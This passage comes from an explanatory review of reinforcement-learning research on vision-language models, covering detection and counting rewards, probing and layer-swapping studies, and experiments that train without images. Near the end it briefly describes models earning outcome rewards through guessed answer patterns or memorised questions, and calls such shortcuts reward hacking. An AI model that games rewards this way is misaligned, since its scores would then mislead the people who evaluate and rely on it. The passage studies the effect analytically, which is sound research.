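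The method of pairing predictions with true objects also mattered. When Yu and colleagues paired them in the order listed instead of searching for the best pairing, the AP of their final detection model fell from 31.9 to 23.5, while counting accuracy fell by a point or less. Under the simpler rule, a model that boxes two dogs perfectly but lists them in the opposite order from the true objects may earn no reward.

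### How strict the threshold should be

A low IoU threshold rewards inaccurate boxes, but a high one gives a model almost no rewards to learn from early in training. *One RL to See Them All* (Ma, Du et al., 2025) describes V-Triune, a training method meant to avoid both problems by raising the threshold during training. The reward equals the IoU if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. For a box 200 pixels wide, these thresholds allow a sideways error of about 16, 5 and 1 pixels, compared with 66 at a threshold of 0.5.

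With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse at images with several objects. At 0.99 it learned steadily but slowly, and the rising schedule gave the best balance. The model stopped improving early with a looser schedule that ended at 0.85, and learned slowly at first with one that began at 0.9. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.5 to many coarse boxes earning similar rewards. That may not be the whole explanation, since their formula still gives a higher reward for an IoU of 0.9 than for 0.6. Few annotations are likely to be accurate to one pixel, so the model may also learn the annotators' habits in the last stage.

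Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a much lower threshold worked best in *Visual-RFT++*, an extension of their earlier work. With eight training images per category, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave 45.1, 47.4 and 43.6 AP. The two results are compatible if the best threshold depends on how long the model is trained. The few-shot detection runs lasted only 200 steps, and a threshold of 0.5 also did well early in the V-Triune experiments.

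### Counting by pointing and reading text

V-Triune rewards counting by checking whether the number is correct. In Perception-R1, the model instead marks each object with a point, and the number of points is its count. The program pairs the points with the true positions and bases the reward on the distances between them. Errors that cancel out in the total, as in the ladybird example, still lower the reward because the extra point is far from the object the model missed.

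For text reading, Yu and colleagues based the reward on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's transcription into the correct text. Misreading one digit on a full page lowers this reward only slightly, whereas a reward that required an exact match would give the page 0. Training reduced the model's edit distance on English pages from 8.0 to 3.5 (lower is better). On Chinese pages, which were not in the training data, it fell only from 10.0 to 9.0.

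### Gains over supervised training

Yu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the annotations. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B for detection and Qwen2-VL-2B for everything else. In the three RefCOCO tests, the model has to box the one object that a phrase describes, and a box counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. PageOCR measures how well the model reads text.

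| Test | Before | Supervised | RL | Supervised, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| RefCOCO+ | 77.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 83.3 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| PageOCR | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| PixMo-Count, validation | 60.2 | 58.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| PixMo-Count, test | 50.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| COCO detection (AP) | 16.1 | 25.9 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

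The researchers write that RL falls behind supervised training on the easier tasks, locating what a phrase describes and reading text. But their figures show RL slightly ahead of supervised training alone on both tasks, and combining the two methods helped only with reading text.

RL's lead over supervised training is much larger in counting and detection, where the answer is a list. A likely reason is that supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the annotation token by token. This treats a correct list in a different order as an error and doesn't directly measure how far a wrong coordinate is from the right one. A matching reward ignores order and can account for distance.

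Liu, Qu and colleagues trained VisionReasoner from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 7,000 examples. COCO detection rose from 29.2 to 37.7 AP, and accuracy on the PixMo-Count test set rose from 53.1 to 70.7. Changes on the RefCOCO tests ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.8. The base model could already find a single named object fairly well, so most of the improvement came from finding all the objects in a scene. The AP scores are rough because VisionReasoner gives no confidence values. The researchers used the size of each box instead, which they say underestimates AP.

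Visual-RFT compares methods on very small training sets. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B on eight COCO categories for 200 steps with each method. Before this training, the model had an AP of 19.6.

| Images per category | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| 16 | 31.3 | 46.8 |

A single image per category can hardly teach a model what a cat looks like, so RL probably improved how the model uses what it already knows, such as how many boxes it lists and how it assigns confidence. The stronger 7B model had less room to improve. With four images per category, its score rose from 43.0 to 54.3 with RL and to 44.1 with supervised training.

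The skill also extended to categories outside the training set. When the 2B model was trained on 65 COCO categories, its AP on 15 others rose from 9.8 to 31.3 with RL and to 13.6 with supervised training. *Visual-RFT++* repeats this test with a different split, training on ten images from each of 48 categories and testing on 17 others. RL again scored higher, at 27.9 against 16.7, but its lead shrank from 17.7 points to 11.2. For the 7B model, the lead shrank from 10.1 points to 5.4. Most other perception results in the 2026 paper are repeated from the original, so they are not independent confirmation.

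### Whether written reasoning helps

Most of these models write out their reasoning before they give coordinates, although it is not obvious what this adds to drawing a box. Yu and colleagues trained and tested their models with and without a reasoning stage.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| RefCOCO+ | 67.9 | 81.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 71.3 | 85.7 |
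| PageOCR | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| PixMo-Count, test | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| COCO detection (AP) | 25.7 | 28.1 |

Reasoning lowered every score. On the RefCOCO tests and PageOCR, the model that reasoned did much worse than the untrained model, which had scored 86.8 on RefCOCO. Reasoning may not help with these tasks, but such a large drop suggests that the small model also handled the reasoning format badly.

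Liu, Qu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their 7B model and got a different result. Both versions beat the untrained model, and reasoning brought a significant gain on the harder queries of ReasonSeg. Queries in this test describe the target indirectly, as in asking for "the thing you would use to open the bottle" instead of "the corkscrew". The model has to infer which object is meant before it can look for it, and text is well suited to that step.

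The type of query therefore explains much of the disagreement, and model size may explain some of it. Size can't explain all of it, because Visual-RFT's 2B model improved with reasoning switched on, even though it was built on the same base as most of the Perception-R1 models. Liu, Sun and colleagues credit the reasoning for part of this improvement, but they support the claim with example responses rather than a training run without reasoning.

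Response lengths are further evidence that simple localization needs little reasoning. The V-Triune experiments trained one model on eight tasks together. Its responses to puzzles grew longer during training, while its responses to detection questions stayed short. VisionReasoner wrote an average of 62 words for plain object names and 71 for ReasonSeg queries. A reward for not repeating sentences shortened its reasoning and improved its scores.

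Three experts also judged VisionReasoner's reasoning on 200 ReasonSeg examples. They found that it described the image correctly in 97.0% of cases and agreed with the model's final answer in 90.5%. In the 26 cases where the predicted region had an IoU below 0.25, agreement fell to 46.2%, as the model had often written about one thing and marked another.

### Carry-over to questions about images

Training on boxes and points does little to improve general visual question answering, but it does not seem to harm it. After training on counting alone, Perception-R1 stayed within a point of its base model on MMBench, MMStar, ScienceQA, SeedBench and AI2D. It gained 3.3 points on MM-Vet and 11.7 on LLaVA-Bench, two tests with free-form answers. VisionReasoner improved by 0.2 to 1.8 points on tests of charts, documents, real-world photographs and university-level questions.

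Ma and colleagues tested the carry-over more directly by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 60 steps on only reasoning tasks, only perception tasks, or both.

| Training tasks | MathVista | MathVision | COCO, several objects (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 71.7 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Perception only | 68.2 | 29.6 | 37.4 |
| Both | 71.4 | 30.5 | 38.6 |

The perception-only model scored 68.2 on MathVista, the same score several other studies report for the untrained model, so better localization apparently did not help with mathematics. The model trained on the mixture came close to the best specialist in mathematics and beat both specialists in detection, even though it trained on fewer examples of each task. All three runs froze the vision encoder because updating it had destabilized training and damaged detection. The gains therefore came from the language model making better use of the same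 visual features.

Localization training did not carry over to every kind of image. The final V-Triune model, trained for longer on all eight tasks, scored 23.9 on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate elements in software screenshots. MM-Eureka, which was trained only on mathematics, scored 24.2. Adding about 3,000 screenshot examples to the mixed training raised the score from 23.9 to 31.7 in the same 60 steps.

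*Visual-RFT++* extends the training to questions about rotated, blurred or otherwise distorted images, which the model can repair or crop by writing code. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.1 without code, 37.8 when prompted to use it, and 50.7 after RL. Any response with a code block received the full reward, regardless of what the code did. A stricter reward for resembling a reference program lowered the score to 28.4, below the untrained model's, probably because it penalized other programs that worked equally well.

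## Whether the gains come from seeing or from reasoning

When a model draws better boxes or counts more accurately, its answers themselves show that its perception has improved. Higher scores on visual mathematics are less direct evidence. The argument from such a score to better sight has four premises:

1. After training, the model answers more questions about images correctly.
2. Answering those questions requires the image.
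3. The improvement lies in the model's ability to see.
4. The model learned that ability from the training images.

The test scores support premise 1, and researchers test premises 2 and 4 by withholding images at test time or during training. Premise 3 can fail even if a question requires the image, because the question may also require reasoning. Suppose a model reads 60% of diagrams correctly and reasons correctly about half of those, so it solves 30% of the problems. Its score would rise to 42% if its reasoning improved from 50% to 70%, or if its reading improved from 60% to 84%. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring reading and reasoning separately.

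"Seeing" is also ambiguous. Training might make the vision encoder extract more detail, help the language model use the same visual tokens better, or make the written reasoning describe the image more accurately. The studies below measure different things, which explains some of their disagreement.

### Separate scores for vision and reasoning

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared models before a cold start, after it, and after RL. They used the released versions of OpenMMReasoner, ReVisual-R1 and MMR1, another model trained in this order. All three began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers call their method a "Frankenstein-style" analysis because it takes models apart and reassembles them, but they began with three measures:

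- **Vision** is the share of general image questions that the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black picture in its place.
- **Vision-to-reasoning alignment** is the share of visual mathematics questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description accompanied by a black picture.
- **Reasoning** is its accuracy on text-only mathematics problems.

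The average score on four visual reasoning tests rose at every stage of all three recipes. The separate measures were less consistent.

| Recipe | Measure | Base model | After cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 55 | 61 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 |
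| ReVisual-R1 | Vision | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 56 | 59 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 |

RL lowered the vision score in two recipes and raised it in the third. Alignment is the only measure that RL improved in all three, by 3 to 8 points. The study gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A vision score can fall without the model seeing any worse, because the score excludes questions that the model can also answer with a black picture in place of the image. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those with the black picture too, so its vision score is 40. If training raises these numbers to 62 and 27, the score falls to 35 even though the model answers more questions correctly with the image. Alignment can rise even if the model reads the image no better than before, because it requires two correct answers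 to a mathematics problem, and better reasoning makes both more likely.

### Swapping and freezing layers

Li and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible for the improvement. To locate visual processing in the base model, they made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects. They replaced one image's visual tokens at a single layer with the other's and checked whether the answer changed. Recognizing objects depended mainly on early layers, while counting, reading text and locating objects also involved middle ones. When they skipped single layers on math problems given as text, skipping late layers hurt performance most.

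The researchers next divided the 28 language-model layers into three roughly equal groups and copied groups from the RL-trained model into the cold-start model, without further training. The table shows how alignment and reasoning changed relative to the cold-start model.

| Layers copied from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4, +3 | +5, +1 | +3, +4 |
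| Early and middle | +8, 0 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Late only | +3, −5 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Early only | +2, −5 | +10, +19 | 0, +4 |

Li and colleagues tried six combinations of layers, and only the middle and late layers together raised both measures in every recipe. They infer that RL mainly refines these layers. But one of the six gains from that combination was a single point, and MMR1 improved far more when it received only the early layers. That hybrid scored 79 on text mathematics, 17 points above the complete RL-trained model. This suggests that the measure is noisy or that the important layers vary between recipes.

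In the freezing test, the researchers repeated OpenMMReasoner's RL stage at a small scale and prevented one group of layers from changing.

| Layers that RL could change | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cold-start model) | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| All | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| All except early | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| All except middle | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| All except late | 30 | 27 | 34 |

When Li and colleagues froze the late layers, training still raised alignment by 6 of the 8 points that full training added, and reasoning by all 8, which contradicts their claim that freezing those layers eliminates the gains. Other layers apparently compensated. The evidence for a change in the middle and late layers therefore comes mainly from the swapping test, and neither test shows a consistent gain in vision.

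### Information in the encoder and the language layers

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder more directly in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on tasks that take several turns: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, combining two playing cards to make 12, pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle Sokoban, and finding objects in simulated rooms. The success rate on the lake task rose from 16% to 78%.

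To separate perception from planning, the researchers also asked simple questions about single images, such as how many holes the lake has or which object is straight ahead. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points during RL. Supervised training on 2,400 expert demonstrations per task did not improve accuracy, although it also used images from the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that predict the answer to such a question from the model's internal features. If a probe becomes more accurate during RL, the relevant information has become easier to extract at that point in the model.

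| Location of the probe | Lake: accuracy before → after RL | Sokoban: accuracy before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | between 66 and 69 throughout | between 21 and 24 throughout |
| Middle language layer | 80.6 → 91.7 | 47.9 → 63.6 |
| Final language layer | 80.6 → 85.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 |

Training Qwen3-VL-4B on the lake task produced the same pattern. Its accuracy on the image questions rose from 42.2% to 51.9%, while the encoder probe stayed near 72%.

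Probe accuracy measures how easily a small network can extract information, rather than how much information is present. The language layers receive the image only through the encoder, so they cannot have acquired information about it that the encoder missed, yet the probe was more accurate in those layers even before RL.

The untrained model also made poor use of the information in its layers. It answered only 28.9% of the lake questions correctly, while a probe on its final layer reached 80.6%. It could therefore have improved a lot without any change in the encoder.

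One possible mechanism is attention, which is how a language model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. During RL, the average attention to an image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average for all tokens. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning tokens attended more to the image after RL, mainly in later layers. Both results are averages, so attention to the image may still decline over the course of a long response.

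To test whether attention affects accuracy, Zhang and colleagues increased it artificially in the untrained model. Attention normally computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices derived from the tokens and d is a scaling constant. The researchers changed this to

softmax( QKᵀ/√d + λM ) V

where M is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. A positive λ multiplies the weight of every image token by the same factor before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Applied to the later half of the layers, this raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.9% on the lake questions and from 25.0% to 27.9% on Sokoban. Increasing attention to text instead lowered both scores.

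The direction of the gains supports the proposed mechanism, but the gains are small. They amount to nine more correct answers on the 180-question lake test and four more on the 140-question Sokoban test. The paper also does not state whether RL could change the encoder. If the encoder was frozen, its stable probe scores are not evidence about what RL could have taught it.

### Fifty geometry problems

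For visual mathematics, *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on geometry problems with a reward for the answer and the format. Annotators read the models' responses to 50 MathVista problems before and after training and marked any false description of the figure that mattered for the solution. The detection model of the same name, by Yu and colleagues, is unrelated.

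| Description of the figure | Final answer | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 19 | 23 |
| Correct | Wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 11 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 17 | 11 |

Correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but correct descriptions rose only from 22 to 24. Half of the net gain in correct answers came from responses that misdescribed the figure. This is strong evidence that better perception does not explain the whole rise in accuracy.

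Xiao and colleagues go further and conclude that training with an outcome reward fails to improve perception effectively. They base this on McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same problems and uses only those where exactly one model described the figure correctly. For Qwen2-VL-7B, there were six such problems. The original model described the figure correctly in one, and the trained model in five.

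If training had no effect, each discordant case would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 1 against 5, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result does not establish an improvement, but it does not rule one out either. With six discordant cases, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all six favour the same model (2/64, or 0.03). If training really corrected five descriptions for every one it spoiled, the chance that all six cases would favour the trained model would be (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. The test would therefore miss this large effect two times out of three.

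Correct descriptions rose from 19 to 23, a gain of 8 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval −1 to 17). A test five times as large with the same proportions, 5 against 25, would have given a p-value of about 0.0003. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the split was 2 against 4 (p = 0.69), which is even less informative.

### A reward for describing the figure

Xiao and colleagues attributed the weak improvement in perception to the outcome reward, so they added a visual perception reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions to the training problems, and the researchers kept the 1,442 with a correct answer. A text model then extracted visual facts, such as "GE = 10", from each solution. In a manual check of 100 samples, 96 had no errors in these facts.

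During RL, the same text model judges which of the facts appear in the response. If the response states three of four facts correctly, its visual perception reward is 0.75. The total reward adds this, with a weight of 0.7 in the main experiment, to the weighted rewards for the answer and the format. It also includes a penalty for repetition, because the visual perception reward made responses more repetitive.

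| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answer and format rewards | With perception reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.1 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| MathVerse | 47.4 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| MathVision | 25.1 | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.0 | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| MathVerse, whole problem in the image | 42.2 | 47.1 | 50.1 |

Over eight tests, the average score rose from 50.6 with the usual rewards to 53.0 with a repetition penalty and a perception reward added. Adding only the repetition penalty raised the average to 51.7, so the perception reward contributed about 1.4 points. The benefit also depended on the size of the judge. With a 7B judge instead of the usual 32B one, the trained model scored below the untrained model on MathVerse and MathVision.

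On the same 50 problems, the trained model now did better than the original on 10 and worse on 2 (p = 0.04). This is moderate evidence that training improved the model's descriptions, but weaker evidence that the new reward teaches perception better than an outcome reward does, because the paper reports no direct test between the two trained models. One significant result and one non-significant result can easily come from effects of similar size. The reward may also have taught the model to state visual facts it previously used without mentioning, although the higher scores suggest that more than its writing changed.

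### Evidence that perception improves

In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about RL. They built MathLens, a test of 926 geometry problems, from symbolic descriptions that list every fact in a figure. They used each problem's list to generate a new diagram, an equivalent text description and about seven simple questions, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees.

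The simple questions test perception, and the text version tests reasoning without an image. If a model passes both but fails the original problem, the researchers classify the error as "multimodal-specific". This category covers failures to combine the two skills and any perceptual difficulties the simple questions miss.

All the RL-trained models improved on the perception questions. A strong text-only cold start mainly improved reasoning, and the RL on images that followed mainly improved perception. RL without a cold start modestly improved both. For example, VL-Rethinker-7B scored 2.2 points higher than the model it was built from on the text versions of the problems and 2.5 points higher on the diagrams.

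RL also made answers more consistent across altered diagrams, such as those with rotated figures or renamed points. VL-Rethinker's agreement between versions rose from 31.0% to 37.3%. Models became better at perceiving parallel lines and points on a common line, but still had difficulty with lengths and right angles. As perception and reasoning errors fell, a growing share of the remaining errors were multimodal-specific.

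Even the simple questions do not test sight alone, because a text-only cold start also improved scores on them. Chung and colleagues found that words such as "Wait" were more frequent in answers that had changed from wrong to right than in answers that were right all along. They suggest the model had learned to reconsider its first interpretation of a figure. The study also compares public models trained on different data, so the order of training may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

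### What could reconcile the studies

Part of the disagreement may depend on whether RL can change the encoder. Detection improved in the V-Triune experiments with a frozen encoder, but a trainable one may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which Direct Preference Optimization produced stronger and more localized visual features than supervised training. That method learns from pairs of better and worse responses, unlike GRPO with verifiable rewards, so the result may not carry over.

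How well the model reasons before RL probably matters too, because an outcome reward favours accurate reading only as far as it makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose the model still gets the right answer 10% of the time when it misreads a problem. If it solves only 30% of the problems it reads correctly, accurate reading raises its chance of a reward by 20 percentage points. If a text-only cold start increases that 30% to 90%, the difference becomes 80 points, and RL has a much stronger signal for improving perception. This would explain why Chung and colleagues found the clearest perceptual gains after strong text training.

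Guessing weakens the training signal for accurate description, because a model can be rewarded for a correct answer even when it has misdescribed the image. Xiao and colleagues found that, among the problems it misdescribed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 39% correctly before RL and 58% afterwards. They trained without a text-only cold start, which may be another reason the descriptions improved so little.

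Different measures can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Li and colleagues found that ReVisual-R1's vision score fell from 40 to 35 during RL, while Chung and colleagues reported better perception. Li and colleagues used general images and excluded questions that the model could answer without them, whereas Chung and colleagues tested simple facts about geometry diagrams. The model may have become better at reading diagrams but not photographs.

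Premise 3 is therefore best supported when "seeing" means using visual information that the encoder already provides. None of the four studies shows that RL with verifiable rewards makes the encoder extract more information from images. Testing for this effect would require training the same model with a frozen and a trainable encoder, each with and without a text-only cold start, and applying all the measures to the same images.

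## Gains learned without images

To check whether a model learned from its training images, researchers can run the same reinforcement learning without them. In this blind training, they remove the images or replace them with blank ones, then test the model with real images. Any improvement is called a blind gain, since the model cannot have learned it from the training images.

Blind training, which withholds images during training, tests premise 4, that the model learned its new ability from the training images. Experiments that withhold images only at test time do not test this premise.

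| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Can a model answer this item without the image? | Ask the same question with and without its image |
| Does a trained model use the image at test? | Give one trained model the right image, a blank one or a wrong one |
| Did the model learn from images in training? | Train one copy with images and one without, then test both with images |

A model can get better at visual problems through training without images and still need the image to solve each problem. Similarly, a student who learns trigonometry from a book without figures will solve more problems about figures afterwards, but will still need to look at each figure.

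### Items that need no image

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested premise 2, that the questions require the image, by giving the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B seven benchmarks with and without images. On multiple-choice questions, dividing the blind score by the normal score is misleading, since guessing earns points in both. They therefore subtract the accuracy c that random guessing would reach:

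corrected retention = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

A value of 1 means that the model does as well without the image, and 0 means that it can only guess.

| Test | With image | Without image | Chance | Simple ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
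| MathVista, free answers | 50.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Without the image, the model keeps two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse and about a quarter on BLINK, a test of visual perception. The simple ratio, which doesn't correct for chance, is similar for the two benchmarks. Part of the MathVerse result is by design, because some versions of each problem put most of the information in the text. Premise 2 is still weak for a score that pools these versions.

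Test designers can make it much harder for models to answer without seeing the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 tasks about things that an image or video implies without showing them, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, so they cannot eliminate options, and an answer must meet every criterion on a written list. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, solved 53.6% of the tasks with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Human participants solved 93.1%.

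Only 4 of the 522 tasks were passed without images on all three attempts. Guo and colleagues found that the passes without images were concentrated on questions with two possible answers. Random guessing on 69 such questions would also produce a score of 6.6%, with about 9 tasks passed on all three attempts, so guessing is enough to explain the result. A test like this establishes premise 2, but it cannot show the source of a model's improvement on it.

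### Trained models with missing or wrong images

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 visual reasoning questions, with the images included, and withheld images only at test. Averaged over six tests, the model trained with GRPO scored 62.0 with the real images, 59.8 with black or white pictures and 58.3 with text alone. A model trained with DAPO scored 55.8, 55.4 and 56.3. Gao and colleagues conclude that both models had become "blind reasoners" that rely on language.

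There are reasons to doubt these figures. On Geometry3K, a set of plane geometry problems, the GRPO model's score fell only 6 points without images, from 40.2 to 34.1. On the same benchmark, the score of a 3B model that Ye and colleagues trained with images fell from 41.3 to 10.4. Model size may explain some of the difference, but an example in *Thinking with Deltas* suggests another cause. The question is how many items in a bar chart sold fewer than five units in at least one store. With a blank picture, the DAPO model listed sales of 6 and 3 for one item, 9 and 5 for another and 5 and 7 for a third, the same numbers it read from the real chart.

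The model could not have produced six exact values from general answer patterns alone. It had probably memorized the question, or the image was still available in some form. Ye and colleagues trained on a decontaminated version of ViRL39K, which should reduce the risk of memorization.

Testing a model with wrong images can be more informative than testing it with blank ones. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* summarizes the paper *Beyond Accuracy*, which compares three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions: the original, one trained by RL on text alone, and one trained by RL on images and text. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the text-trained model answered 56% correctly with the right images and 65% with images from other questions.

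The two scores would have been equal if the model had ignored the images, so the images evidently influenced its answers, and the correct images made them worse. A possible explanation is that the model had learned which answer usually fits the wording of a question, and that relevant images sometimes led it to change that answer while irrelevant ones did not.

The version trained with images had the highest accuracy across four medical tests, at 58.8%. But swapping the image changed only 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the original model. Cohere Labs presents this as a loss of visual grounding, meaning fewer answers depend on the image. This is reasonable, but an unsure model also changes its answers more often even when the image gives no reason to, and training tends to make answers more stable. The PathVQA result avoids this problem because it compares accuracy.

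### Physics problems with black images

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the training process. They first rewrote each of 1,000 physics problems in four versions with the same answer, moving information step by step from the text into the image.

| Version | Content of the image | Average accuracy of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | No image; the text describes everything | 49.2 |
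| Level 2 | The structure, such as how a circuit is connected | 46.1 |
| Level 3 | The structure with its values and labels | 38.7 |
| Level 4 | The whole problem, with the statement in handwriting | 35.8 |

Accuracy dropped most when the values moved into the image, since the model then has to read each number and assign it to the right object. A group of 100 high-school students showed no such decline, scoring 54.0% on Level 1 and 56.0% on Level 4.

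Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems, which GPT-5-mini had selected because solving them requires the images. They trained it once with the real images and once with a black picture in place of every image, then tested both models with normal images.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| RL with real images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
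| RL with black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

The model improved at least as much when trained without the images, even on Level 4, where it can't solve any problem without reading the picture. The lead of the run without images is too small to mean much, since a score near 20% on the benchmark's 800-problem test set has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The similarity between the two runs is the stronger result, because the real images should have helped most on Level 4 if they had taught the model to read diagrams.

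Xiang and colleagues also emphasize that the gap between text and image widened. Most of the increase follows from the higher scores. Before training, the model's Level 4 accuracy was 65% of its Level 1 accuracy. If this share had stayed constant, the gap would have grown to 6.5 points after training with real images and 7.4 after training with black ones, close to the observed 7.5 and 7.9. Training therefore barely changed the proportion of the model's physics ability that it could apply to a picture.

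Other tests gave mixed results. Qwen3-VL-4B gained clearly more from training on real images than on black ones on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. On the mathematics tests MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often produced much of the gain from real images, and in several cases all of it. These comparisons use each run's best score at any point, which exaggerates gains when scores fluctuate.

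### Geometry problems with gray canvases

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye and colleagues varied both the training and test images in one experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 100 steps, with three runs under each of four conditions. The model received the real image, a caption, no image, or a uniform gray canvas.

| Training condition | Gain with real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with gray test images |
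|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | +23.8 | 1 | +1.9 |
| Captions | +17.1 | 0.72 | +2.4 |
| No images | +13.7 | 0.57 | +1.5 |
| Gray canvases | +12.5 | 0.52 | +1.4 |

Gray-canvas training recovered about half of the gain. The share was higher in the 7B model, at 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.92), although this comparison is based on one run per condition.

Blind training taught the model more than to state its answer where the program could find it. Ye and colleagues looked at the 497 of 601 test questions on which the untrained model had already given a readable answer, and gray-canvas training still recovered 51% of the real-image gain there. Xiang and colleagues measured the gains Qwen2.5-VL-7B made after it had almost perfected its answer format. It gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with real images and 19.1 with black ones. Images contributed more on MathVerse, where the corresponding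 gains were 9.6 and 3.9.

### How unsolvable problems can teach

Xiang and colleagues explain how a model can learn from visual problems without seeing the images. A single problem may be unsolvable without its diagram, but thousands of such problems share formulas, phrasing, answer options and typical answers that the model can learn.

Suppose a problem reads "Find angle A" and all its measurements are in the missing figure. Angles of 30, 45 and 60 degrees are common in textbooks, so a model that guesses a likely one may be right 10% of the time. Then 41% of its groups of five responses contain both right and wrong answers and so produce an update. The update reinforces the guess in the lucky responses, along with the choice of a suitable theorem, careful algebra and a clear final answer.

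At test time, knowing the common answers helps with or without a picture, whereas better algebra helps only when the model has numbers to work with. In the geometry experiment, the model trained on gray canvases gained 12.5 points with real test images and 1.4 with gray ones, so little of its improvement came from better guessing. Most of it seems to come from better problem-solving combined with the model's existing ability to read figures.

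Xiang and colleagues looked for the source of the blind gains by deleting parts of the training text. The blind gain of Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVerse peaked at about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and was almost zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, the gain fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. Deleting only the answer options reduced the gains in mathematics, but in physics no single element (numbers, formulas or options) accounted for them.

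The deletion experiments show that the gains depend on the text. They cannot separate learned answer patterns from general practice in reasoning, because a model cannot practise reasoning without a question. Outcome-based training rewards both equally, which is why answer-pattern shortcuts also count as reward hacking.

### Which skills improved and which declined

To find out what the geometry training had changed, Ye and colleagues built pairs of pictures that share a question but differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. A model passes only if it answers correctly for both pictures. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice and always fails, so the scores don't need to be corrected for guessing.

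| Task | Untrained 3B model | Real images | Gray canvases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value at a marked position | 32.0 | +14.3 | +13.8 |
| Find a named point and read its coordinate | 45.5 | +1.8 | −2.8 |
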